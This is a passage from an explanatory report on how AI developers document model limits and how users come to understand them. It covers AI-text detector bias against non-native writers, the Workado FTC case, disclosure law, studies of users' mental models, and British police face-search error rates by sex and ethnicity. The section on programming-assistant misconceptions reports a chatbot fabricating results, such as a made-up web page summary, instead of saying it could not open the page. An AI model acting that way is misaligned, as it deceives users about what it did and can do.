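A developer can score highly on transparency without telling buyers which groups its model serves poorly. None of the index's 100 questions is specifically about results by user group. Mamirov and colleagues had language models search for and grade public documents, and allotted 3 of 100 points to evaluations of fairness and bias. They rate xAI among the best documented developers, at about 80%, although it came joint last in the index. The two scores measure different things. Mamirov and colleagues give most weight to safety tests, while Wan and colleagues also ask about training data, computing and how people use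 the models.

### Whether anyone reads the documents

In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, one of the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. Some people therefore seem to have noticed the cards, though the longer text may simply have made the models easier to find. The researchers measured only downloads, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone avoided a use that a card warned against.

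Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, ask who a disclosure is for and which decision it should inform. Few model cards make this clear. A programmer choosing between models wants benchmark scores, whereas a school needs to know whether a teacher may act on the result for one pupil. A single document can serve both only if its writer has considered what each reader needs.

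### A detector sold for the wrong kind of text

A model's limits can be known, recorded and published, and still not reach the customer. Workado, a company in Arizona, sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and named blog posts and Wikipedia among the training material. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), the company used a free model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis and trained only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

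The students had tested their model on other kinds of text and put the results online. On non-academic writing its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado's customers were mostly checking marketing copy and similar writing. The complaint alleges that the company used the students' figure for academic text and ran no tests of its own.

Even the FTC's announcement of the settlement gives the model's accuracy on general text as 53%, when that figure is the share of AI-written texts it caught. If half the texts in the students' test were AI-written and both figures came from the same run, the model was right about 96% of the human-written ones. It would then have missed many AI-written texts but wrongly flagged few human-written ones, and a customer would want to know which kind of error is more common.

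### AI-text detectors and non-native writers

People who use AI-text detectors depend unusually heavily on what the seller tells them. A plagiarism checker shows a teacher the passage that a student copied, but a detector returns only a verdict and a score, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, so the teacher has nothing to check the verdict against.

In January 2023 OpenAI released a detector with an unusually frank list of limits. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a set of difficult English texts, the tool caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. It also describes the tool as very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and much worse in languages other than English. A teacher could use the two percentages to estimate how often a flag would be wrong. If 100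 of 1,000 essays were AI-written and the rates held, the tool would flag 26 of them along with 81 human-written essays, so about three out of four flags would be false.

The list did not mention people who write English as a second language. That spring, in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 practice essays from a Chinese education forum, written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the essays as AI-written. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. On 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds, the average false-positive rate was 5.2%.

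The researchers' explanation is that many detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

Here *p* is the probability the language model assigned to each word, given the words before it. If every word had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. AI writing tends to have low perplexity because language models pick likely words, but so does writing by people with small vocabularies.

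To test this, the researchers had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's, and the share wrongly flagged as AI-written fell to 11.8%. When they had it simplify the American essays, the share rose to 56.7%. The second result is weaker evidence, because the detectors may have flagged those essays for being rewritten by ChatGPT. That cannot explain the first result, where fewer essays were flagged after ChatGPT edited them.

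Liang and colleagues call their samples small. The two groups of writers also differed in age and task, and most of the detectors used GPT-2, which was already old. The study shows that these detectors failed badly on these essays, but it does not give an error rate for foreign students in general.

### What the vendors said and what later tests found

Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities already used, added an AI detector in 2023. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports two limits that the company announced after the launch. Scores below 20% were less reliable, and Turnitin raised the minimum length from 150 words to 300 because longer texts gave better results. By then, students had submitted millions of papers under the old rules.

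In August 2023 a Turnitin executive told The Markup (*AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating*) that the company's AI detector should not have the bias Liang and colleagues had found, because its training data included writing by multilingual students. Turnitin had not yet published its own research. When it did, it reported no significant difference between native and non-native writers on texts of at least 300 words, and a larger difference on shorter ones. It pointed out that the 91 essays Liang and colleagues used were all under 150 words, too short for its detector to accept.

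Turnitin had used up to 2,000 texts from each group. A test of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false accusations from 1% to 2.1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller increase. Most of the non-native writers' texts were also short school-type exercises, because Turnitin could find no comparable public collection of full-length work from universities, where much of the harm would occur.

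Later tests suggest the answer depends on the product. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, before and after a native speaker edited them. The manuscripts in this table date from 2018 to 2022, so any flag is almost certainly wrong.

| Detector | Wrongly flagged before editing | Wrongly flagged after editing |
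|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Better English helped writers with one of these detectors and hurt them with another. The study included no native writers, so it cannot show how large the gap is between native and non-native writers. One of its three authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

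Commercial detectors have done much better. Pangram reports that its detector wrongly flagged 0.032% of 25,021 texts by English learners, and none of the 91 TOEFL essays. It says the 0.032% rate is not significantly higher than its general rate of 0.01%. But 0.032% is eight texts, and a rate of 0.01% would give two or three, so the difference is probably not due to chance. It amounts to about two extra errors per 10,000 texts.

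Outside researchers found something similar for GPTZero, another commercial detector. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran it on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, counting an essay as AI-written only if GPTZero was highly confident. It flagged almost no essays from the three years before ChatGPT, and they found no sign that it wrongly flagged foreign applicants more often. However, GPTZero gave them free access, and applicants to a competitive programme probably write better English than most learners.

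These results may not apply to every detector or group. *Who Writes What* (2025) found that writers' proficiency in English consistently affected the accuracy of the detectors it tested. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites only anecdotes of people and detectors mistaking autistic writers' style for a machine's. A vendor that has tested its detector on English learners' writing may not know how well it works on autistic writers' text.

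Vendors usually tell teachers to use their own judgement as well. This advice is sensible, but it relies on people who are not good at the task. Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to guess which essays were AI-written and compared their guesses with GPTZero's verdicts, finding an AUC of 0.70. GPTZero classed as human about a third of the essays the staff thought were probably AI-written.

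### What the law requires

EU law will require many sellers to state such limits, but the requirement does not apply yet. Article 13 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing. Their instructions for use, which deployers must follow, must give the intended purpose, the level of accuracy that the provider tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. "When appropriate", they must also give the system's performance for the specific groups on which people will use it. The technical file that the provider keeps for the authorities must always include accuracy for specific groups, so an inspector may learn more than a buyer.

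An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The listed uses include detecting forbidden behaviour by students during tests. An AI-text detector for exams would seem to qualify, but the same detector might not if it is used on homework.

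Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training, meant to help copyright holders and others. Makers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when these rules took effect. A California law that took effect in January 2026 similarly requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data.

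US law imposes no general duty to report an AI model's performance by group. Medical devices must carry adequate directions for use. In non-binding draft guidance of January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration recommended that labelling for AI devices describe the data, the known limits and the performance in important subgroups, and included a sample model card.

From January 2025, a stricter rule required developers of federally certified health-record software to show users 31 items of information about the predictive tools they supply, including how each tool was trained, which uses to avoid and how its fairness was tested. In December 2025 the health department proposed abolishing the requirement.

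Outside such fields, American companies mainly face the law against deceptive advertising. The FTC's final order against Workado forbids the company to claim an accuracy that it cannot support with reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence and write to its customers. Because this law applies to what a company claims, a seller that publishes no accuracy figure faces less legal risk than one that advertises high accuracy, even though it leaves buyers without information they need.

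### Paperwork and evidence

Critics worry, with good reason, that a duty to document limits will mostly produce paperwork. Developers copy one another's cards, and the practitioners in the datasheet study treated approval as the main question. A provider could fill in every section of a model card with sentences like the one about BERT. Deng and colleagues found that companies have adopted documentation more widely, but the templates often do not suit the product or the way the team works. They urge regulators to hold companies responsible for substance instead of checking that they followed a procedure.

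The best argument for documentation is that other people can use it later, even if the buyer never reads it. The FTC could make its case against Workado because the students had published results for non-academic text. Readers of Turnitin's test can see that it lacked university work, and readers of Pangram's table can count the errors. A general warning that results may vary would not have made any of this possible.

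This argument only supports documents that make testable claims. A hospital can check the claim "Sensitivity was 74% on 210 patients", and it has grounds for a complaint if it finds 50%. A regulator who wants useful documents could therefore ask for just the groups tested, the number of cases in each, the result, and a list of groups that nobody tested. That list is easy to write, and a teacher with a foreign student's essay in 2023 would have learned from it that the detector's result might mean very little.

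## What end users believe about the limits

A teacher who knows that an AI-text detector often flags foreign students' essays can discount its results for them. Whether the teacher does so depends on their mental model, a user's own picture of when a system will be right or wrong. Users build this picture from what the seller tells them, the answers they see, and what they already assume about machines.

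### Measuring a mental model

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong the "error boundary". A user's mental model, meaning their expectation of when the system will be right, is accurate wherever it matches the system's actual performance. A user who mistakenly expects the system to be right trusts a wrong answer, while one who mistakenly expects it to be wrong rejects a right answer.

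Researchers measure a user's mental model of a system by asking the user to predict, case by case, whether the system will be right, then comparing the predictions with the results. Counting correct predictions can mislead, because a user who always expects a 95% accurate system to be right will score 95% without knowing any of its limits. The share of the system's errors that the user expected is a more useful measure. When users give probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions, researchers can calculate an AUC, which here is the chance that a user has more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one.

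The user and the system may also have different information about a case. A doctor may know that a patient isn't taking a prescribed medicine when the hospital's records don't show this, while the model may use test results that the doctor hasn't seen. The model's input can therefore differ between two cases that look the same to the doctor, and its errors on them will seem random.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) cites earlier studies in which teams of people and AI tended to do better when the people understood the AI's abilities more accurately.

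### Learning the limits by experience

It seems reasonable to expect users to learn a model's weaknesses by working with it, as people do with colleagues. Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which online workers inspected objects on an assembly line with the help of an AI called Marvin. Marvin labeled each object as defective or not. A worker who accepted the label earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead press a button that always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. The researchers chose the defective objects at random, so workers could not get better at inspecting them and could earn money only by learning when Marvin would be wrong.

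If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays only when

$$4p-16(1-p)>0,\quad\text{that is, when } p>0.8$$

Workers found out after every object whether they had chosen well, and on average their choices improved. One worker, whose Marvin failed on all small circles, first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and only later realised that colour made no difference. Most of this worker's bad decisions came in the first 45 rounds.

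Simple error boundaries were easier to learn. Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They also earned less when the objects had more visible features, because each error had more possible explanations.

Workers found irregular errors harder to learn. They still learned when Marvin was wrong on only 85% or 70% of the objects in its weak group and right on everything else. In the hardest version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the weak group and 15% of all other objects, and the share of workers who chose the better option stayed near 50% throughout the game. They had less reason to learn in this version, because accepting Marvin's answer on an object outside the weak group earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4. However, the researchers had dropped the lowest-scoring quarter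 of workers to remove people who weren't trying, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

Real models resemble the hardest version, because they make some errors on every kind of case. The model in the earlier example is wrong on 4% of ordinary cases and 40% of the rare kind, which makes up 2% of the total. A user who handles 20 cases a day will see about 16 errors on ordinary cases in a month of 20 working days, and about three on the rare kind. The model is ten times as likely to be wrong on a rare case, but most of the errors the user remembers will be on ordinary ones.

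### Errors that users cannot see

Marvin's workers learned the truth after every round, but users of real systems often do not. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,429 conversations about Python programming from a free chat service that ran on OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. The assistant could not open web pages, run programs or remember earlier sessions. In 450 of the conversations, users wrote as if it had these or other abilities it lacked, for example by giving it a link and asking it to use the data there.

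The assistant clearly refused in only a minority of these conversations. In others it hedged or made up a result. Among the most common misconceptions, clear refusals were rarest where a result was easiest to fake. When a user asks for a summary of a web page and gets a plausible fake, the assistant appears to have read the page, which strengthens the user's false belief that it can. Some of the 450 users may have been testing the assistant rather than misunderstanding it. Many assistants can now browse and run code, so some of these requests would no longer be mistakes, but users still have to know what their own product can do.

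Recognizing an error also takes some knowledge of the subject. In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026) followed 36 students in a graduate data analysis course who could use Google's Gemini assistant for their homework. When the students had plenty of time, those with more technical experience did better. Self-reported familiarity with language models did not predict success. This was one small class, but the result makes sense, because someone who has used an assistant every day for a year may still be unable to tell that it chose the wrong statistical test.

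### When an update moves the errors

A user who has learned a system's limits may have to relearn them after an update. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor using a model that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, the doctor learns that it is reliable for elderly people. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly people, for whom the doctor still trusts its predictions.

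Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned by its compatibility score:

$$C=\frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

A score of 1 means that the update brings no new errors.

In a test of the effect with Marvin, workers judged 150 objects, and an update halfway through raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the new errors were a subset of the old ones. If Marvin had failed on all blue squares, for instance, it might now fail only on small blue squares. These workers earned more than they would have without the update. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right, and they earned less than they would have with the old version.

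The payments made this outcome likely. A worker who already knew Marvin's limits perfectly could gain at most 15 cents from the update over the remaining 75 objects, while accepting one wrong answer cost 16 cents. Where mistakes do little harm, a more accurate model could easily be worth some confusion.

Bansal and colleagues also checked how compatible ordinary updates are. They trained models on 200 examples to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, then trained replacements on 5,000 examples. The replacements were better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, meaning that they got wrong 24% to 60% of the cases the old models had got right. Few real updates involve a 25-fold increase in data, so these scores may be unusually low.

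A developer can reduce the problem by adding a penalty for new errors during training:

$$L_c=L+\lambda D$$

*L* is the usual measure of the model's errors, *D* counts only errors on examples the old model got right, and *λ* sets how much weight those errors get. In the tests, developers could gain a good deal of compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but nearly perfect compatibility reduced accuracy more. The method requires access to the training process, so a company that builds on somebody else's chatbot cannot use it. The company can only test the new version and warn its users about what has changed.

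### Guessing from one answer to the next

Nobody can try a general-purpose chatbot on everything, so users have to guess from a few answers how it will do on other questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied these guesses. People estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

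For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, because they saw no connection between, say, a television comedy and arithmetic. When the questions seemed related, they reasoned much as they would about a person. Wrong answers changed their estimates more often than right ones did. A wrong answer to an easy question made them doubt the model on hard ones, but a right answer to an easy question did little to raise their confidence.

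These habits can fail with language models. Meta's Llama 2 correctly worked out a quantity in economics but then got a simple sum wrong. It also tracked which footballer was playing in which position in one puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes this as local unevenness, where small changes in phrasing or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one in ways that are hard to foresee.

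A more capable model can therefore give worse results in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. The weaker one can do only arithmetic, and users notice this and ask it nothing else, so its answers are always right. The stronger one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users see it solve the harder problems and trust it with all three kinds of problem. If they ask equal numbers of each, a third of its answers are wrong.

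To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's beliefs fitted their results:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum\bigl[y\,b+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)\bigr]}{\sum\bigl[y+\alpha(1-y)\bigr]}$$

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if not, and *b* is the probability a person would assign to the model answering it correctly, after seeing it answer another question. The weight *α* sets how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to doubt a right one. Each value of *α* corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is above a certain threshold, such as 50% for low stakes and 99% for very high stakes.

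| Model | User relies on it above 50% | Above 90% | Above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the largest models after seeing a little of what they can do.

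The evidence for this is weaker than the ranking suggests. At 99%, almost the entire score comes from questions the model got wrong, so it mainly measures how much people would doubt those answers. A score of 0.392 means they would have given Alpaca's wrong answers about a 61% chance of being right. For GPT-4's wrong answers, that chance is only one or two points higher. The formula also divides by the total weight of each model's errors, so making fewer errors does not raise GPT-4's score. The beliefs are predictions, made after a single exchange, by a small language model trained to imitate the survey answers. The scores do support the conclusion that GPT-4's errors were no easier to foresee than those of much weaker models, but somebody using GPT-4 for medical questions would still have met fewer errors than somebody using Alpaca.

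### Answers that sound more certain than they are

Users judge a chatbot's answer partly by how it is written. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared users' confidence in answers with the probabilities the models had assigned to those answers, which chatbots do not normally display. The 301 participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

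The models' own probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants did only slightly better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60. They were also too confident on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, which is less than someone used to chatbots might have expected. This may explain part of the overconfidence, but it cannot explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

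In a further experiment, the models wrote explanations ranging from a single sentence of about nine words to a paragraph of up to 115. Participants had more confidence in the longer explanations but were no better at judging them. Answers that began with "I am not sure" also received much lower ratings than those that began with "I am sure".

### Consultants with GPT-4

In the best-known field experiment on this problem, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave realistic tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2023, with a journal version in 2026). Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and some with GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts.

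About half the consultants did 18 tasks in developing and marketing a new product, which GPT-4 could handle. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better work. The other half advised a company using figures and interviews. Senior consultants had designed this task to look like everyday work, but the researchers had chosen it because GPT-4 could not do it.

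| Advice to the company | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants who gave the correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average rating for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants who used AI were on average 19 percentage points less likely to be right, but they finished sooner and their advice read better, so a client would have had trouble noticing the drop in accuracy. The consultants were specialists working in their own field, so they knew enough to catch the error, and most did.

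The introduction did not protect the consultants and may even have done harm. The 11-point difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 23 points. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that consultants who worked actively with the tool found its limits better than those who used it passively.

The experiment included only one task of this kind, which the researchers picked because the AI would fail. It therefore shows how much damage misplaced trust can do, but not how often consultants face such tasks. GPT-4's failures in 2023 are also a poor guide to what current models get wrong. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that leading systems overtook human experts on a growing set of well-defined tasks between 2023 and 2026, though progress remained uneven.

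Nobody seems to have repeated the consultants' harder task with a current model. The nearest follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), gave workers consulting, management and data analysis tasks, with either one of 13 language models or none. Each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%. Work quality depended less on the model than one might expect, because people tended to stop once the result seemed good enough. The study did not measure what happens when the models are wrong.

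*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested models alone on business cases. The models earned high scores by the usual standard but gave complete answers much less often. Claude Fable 5, a very large model that Anthropic marketed especially for programming, did about as well as the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. A manager who had seen it write excellent software and expected equally large gains in business analysis would have been disappointed. People could therefore still make the consultants' mistake, but how often they do is unknown.

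### What helps users

The most direct remedy is to tell users where the model fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test a model on subgroups and show users short descriptions of the results, for example that the model often misses a certain kind of fake review. In an experiment with 225 people that covered fake reviews, satellite images and bird photographs, these descriptions could make people more accurate. They helped people catch the model's errors and led them to rely on it more where it performed well.

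Users who understand a failure can sometimes prevent it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study from a US research programme on explainable AI, in which people played a war game with an AI that commanded their soldiers. The researchers had built in faults. One AI stopped attacking whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who worked this out learned when not to use the AI, and could lure the enemy out of that corner before using it. The paper suggests that a simpler and less capable AI may make a better partner if people can understand its failures.

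Descriptions of a model's failures cover only those the developer has found, and they help only if the user remembers them at the right moment. Onboarding is meant to help users remember through practice. In 2023 Hussein Mozannar and others built a system that finds regions of the data where people rely on an AI too much or too little, describes each region in words, and trains users on examples from it. The training raised accuracy by about 5% when people looked for traffic lights in blurred pictures. It did not clearly help people who answered questions with ChatGPT, perhaps because they could already use its explanations. Advice on when to trust the AI, given without the training, made people slower and less accurate.

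Unlike this kind of training, the consultants' introduction to prompts taught them how to use GPT-4 rather than where it would fail. The students in the data analysis course also wrote better prompts after a short demonstration of how to work with AI, but Ma and colleagues think learning to evaluate the results would take guided practice and feedback.

Showing users a model's confidence doesn't require a list of known failures, so it could in principle warn them about blind spots as well. Steyvers and colleagues estimated its effect by keeping only the ratings in their data where the wording of the answer happened to match the model's real confidence, for example where "I am not sure" came with a low probability. Participants' confidence in these answers was closer to the answers' actual accuracy, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

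But their decisions did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, and most did not know enough to improve on the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Marvin's workers could press a button to get the correct answer whenever they had doubts. A warning is much less useful to someone who has no such button or colleague to ask, and no time to look things up.

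The signal itself also has limits, because even a calibrated model's confidence may not show which of its answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of such a model that is wrong 25% of the time. Reducing that to 5% by withholding doubtful answers means also withholding more than half of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the user would get fewer than 400, and about 20 of those would still be wrong.

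Descriptions and onboarding have improved people's decisions in some experiments, while showing the model's confidence has so far improved their judgement of its answers more than their decisions. The experiments used different tasks and mostly lasted less than an hour, so we can't use them to rank the remedies for a hospital or a bank. A deployer could combine these remedies by showing a warning alongside the answer only for cases from a group on which the model is known to perform poorly.

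### Reading a fairness report without understanding it

Some tools show users how a system treats each group and leave them to draw their own conclusions. One is FairAware, a dashboard for a system that suggests vacancies to candidates. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested it on 35 human resources workers and 35 job seekers. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and built in biases by age, sex and language skills.

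The dashboard rates how the system treats each group on four measures. Two compare how often different groups receive suggestions. Another checks whether similar candidates get the same result, and the last tests whether the result would change if, for example, a woman's record listed her as a man. The dashboard combines the four into an overall score and lets users choose how much each counts.

Participants chose an attribute, such as age, and had to name the group that was worst off. Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave an unclear answer, usually "gender" instead of "female". The researchers also tested them on how the measures and the overall score worked. The median result was 39.6% before they used the dashboard and 43.2% after.

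The two findings are compatible because the dashboard displays the worst scores prominently, so participants can find the lowest number without knowing what it measures. Participants who spent longer on the tasks were more likely to name the right group, but those who did well on the test were not. The small rise in test results was statistically significant, but some of it may come from practice, since participants took the same test twice within about an hour and there was no comparison group.

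Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Those already familiar with fairness measures felt they understood the dashboard much better than others did, but their results were hardly better. The human resources staff did no better than the job seekers. Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short questions into such tools, such as whether the overall score would rise or fall if one group received fewer suggestions.

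None of FairAware's four measures shows whether the suggested jobs suit the candidates, so even users who read the dashboard correctly would need accuracy figures to find the domains where the system performs poorly.

### What developers know and what users know

A developer can run a model on thousands of cases with known answers and measure a performance gap of a few percentage points between groups. The user in the earlier example meets eight cases of the rare kind in a month, far too few to measure a gap that small. But the developer sees only what is in the data, and a user who is with the patient may notice things the data leave out.

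Developers and users therefore make different mistakes. Developers tend to assume that their test data resemble real use, as most participants did with the stylish photographs of rooms, so an error rate that is accurate for the test data may not hold in real use. They may also fail to recognise a wrong answer in a language or culture they don't know. Users see how the model performs in real use, but they may judge it from a handful of cases. They tend to give too much weight to a few memorable answers and to fluent writing, and they expect a model's abilities to go together as a person's do.

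Sometimes users notice failures that the developer has missed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child neglect see a computer-generated risk score for each family. For a time, a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and others found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and other records, and could often tell that a score didn't fit the family.

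Experts may also know why a pattern in the data is dangerous. In 2015, Rich Caruana and others described a model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia. It had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true in the hospital records. Doctors could explain that hospitals sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have sent home some of the patients most at risk. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. The researchers discovered it only because another model, trained on the same data, had rules that people could read.

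In both cases the experts could compare the model's output with information from outside the model. Developers don't automatically learn of the errors that experts catch this way. Staff who override a wrong score protect one family, but unless someone collects the overrides and looks for patterns, the fault stays in the system and the next user has to notice it again.

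## Knowing a limit and deploying anyway: police face searches in Britain

A fault can also stay in a system after the people in charge of it have found out. Testing and documenting a model's weak domains helps when people don't know about a failure, because they may use the model differently once they learn of it. It doesn't help when they already know, could change how they use the model, and decide to accept the failure instead. That decision can be sensible, since every model makes some errors and the alternative may be worse. Whether it is depends on what they gain from using the model and who is harmed by its errors.

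British police forces search for faces with software that makes errors. Some people in policing knew about these errors and accepted them, while others relied on the software's results without understanding the errors.

### How a face search works

When police have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, a trained operator can use software from the company Cognitec to compare it with images in the Police National Database, which all forces share. The database holds about 19 million custody images, which are police photographs of people they had detained. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. The searches are officially called retrospective facial recognition. Live facial recognition, which scans passers-by in the street, is a separate system.

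The software compares the submitted picture, called the probe image, with the images in the database and scores how similar each pair of faces is. It returns a list of candidates with the most similar face first. The list has a set maximum length and includes only candidates whose scores exceed a set value, the match threshold. The operator looks at the candidates and passes any convincing match to an investigating officer.

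A search can miss a person who is in the database, or it can return somebody else. Raising the threshold removes false candidates but also some correct ones. Testers measure the first kind of error by searching for people who are in the database and counting how often the software finds them. For the second kind they search for people who are not in it, and compute the false-positive identification rate at a threshold *T*:

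$$\mathrm{FPIR}(T)=\frac{\text{searches for absent people that return any candidate scoring above }T}{\text{all searches for absent people}}$$

A single threshold can produce very different false match rates for different groups. Suppose the software's scores for pairs of different people in one group follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. In a second group, whose members it distinguishes less well, the mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is the same. If each search compares the probe with 30,000 people from the same group, a threshold of 0.8 gives a false match in about 0.9% of searches for the first group and 9.7% for the second. The small difference in mean scores produces an elevenfold difference in false matches because only extreme scores pass the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, both rates are below 0.1%.

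### The laboratory's results

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of Cognitec software version 5.5, the version police were using. The laboratory, Britain's national institute for measurement, used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets under 18. It added them to a database of about 180,000 real custody images, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

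Without a threshold, the right person came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The results with a threshold were as follows.

| | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Searches that found the right person** | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| **Searches for absent people that returned somebody** | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
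| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As in Gender Shades, the average hides far worse performance on one combination of sex and skin colour. The false-positive rate also varied with age. At a threshold of 0.8, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

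The strictest threshold, 0.9, eliminated false matches, but the rate of missed matches then differed by race. The software found 97.9% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91.3% of the white people and 86.9% of the Black people.

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 adds far more false matches, relative to the correct matches gained, for some groups than for others. For white women, it adds about 65 correct matches per 1,000 searches for people who are in the database, and about one false match per 1,000 searches for people who are not. For Black women, the same change adds 93 correct matches and 99 false ones.

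### Where the 9.9% comes from

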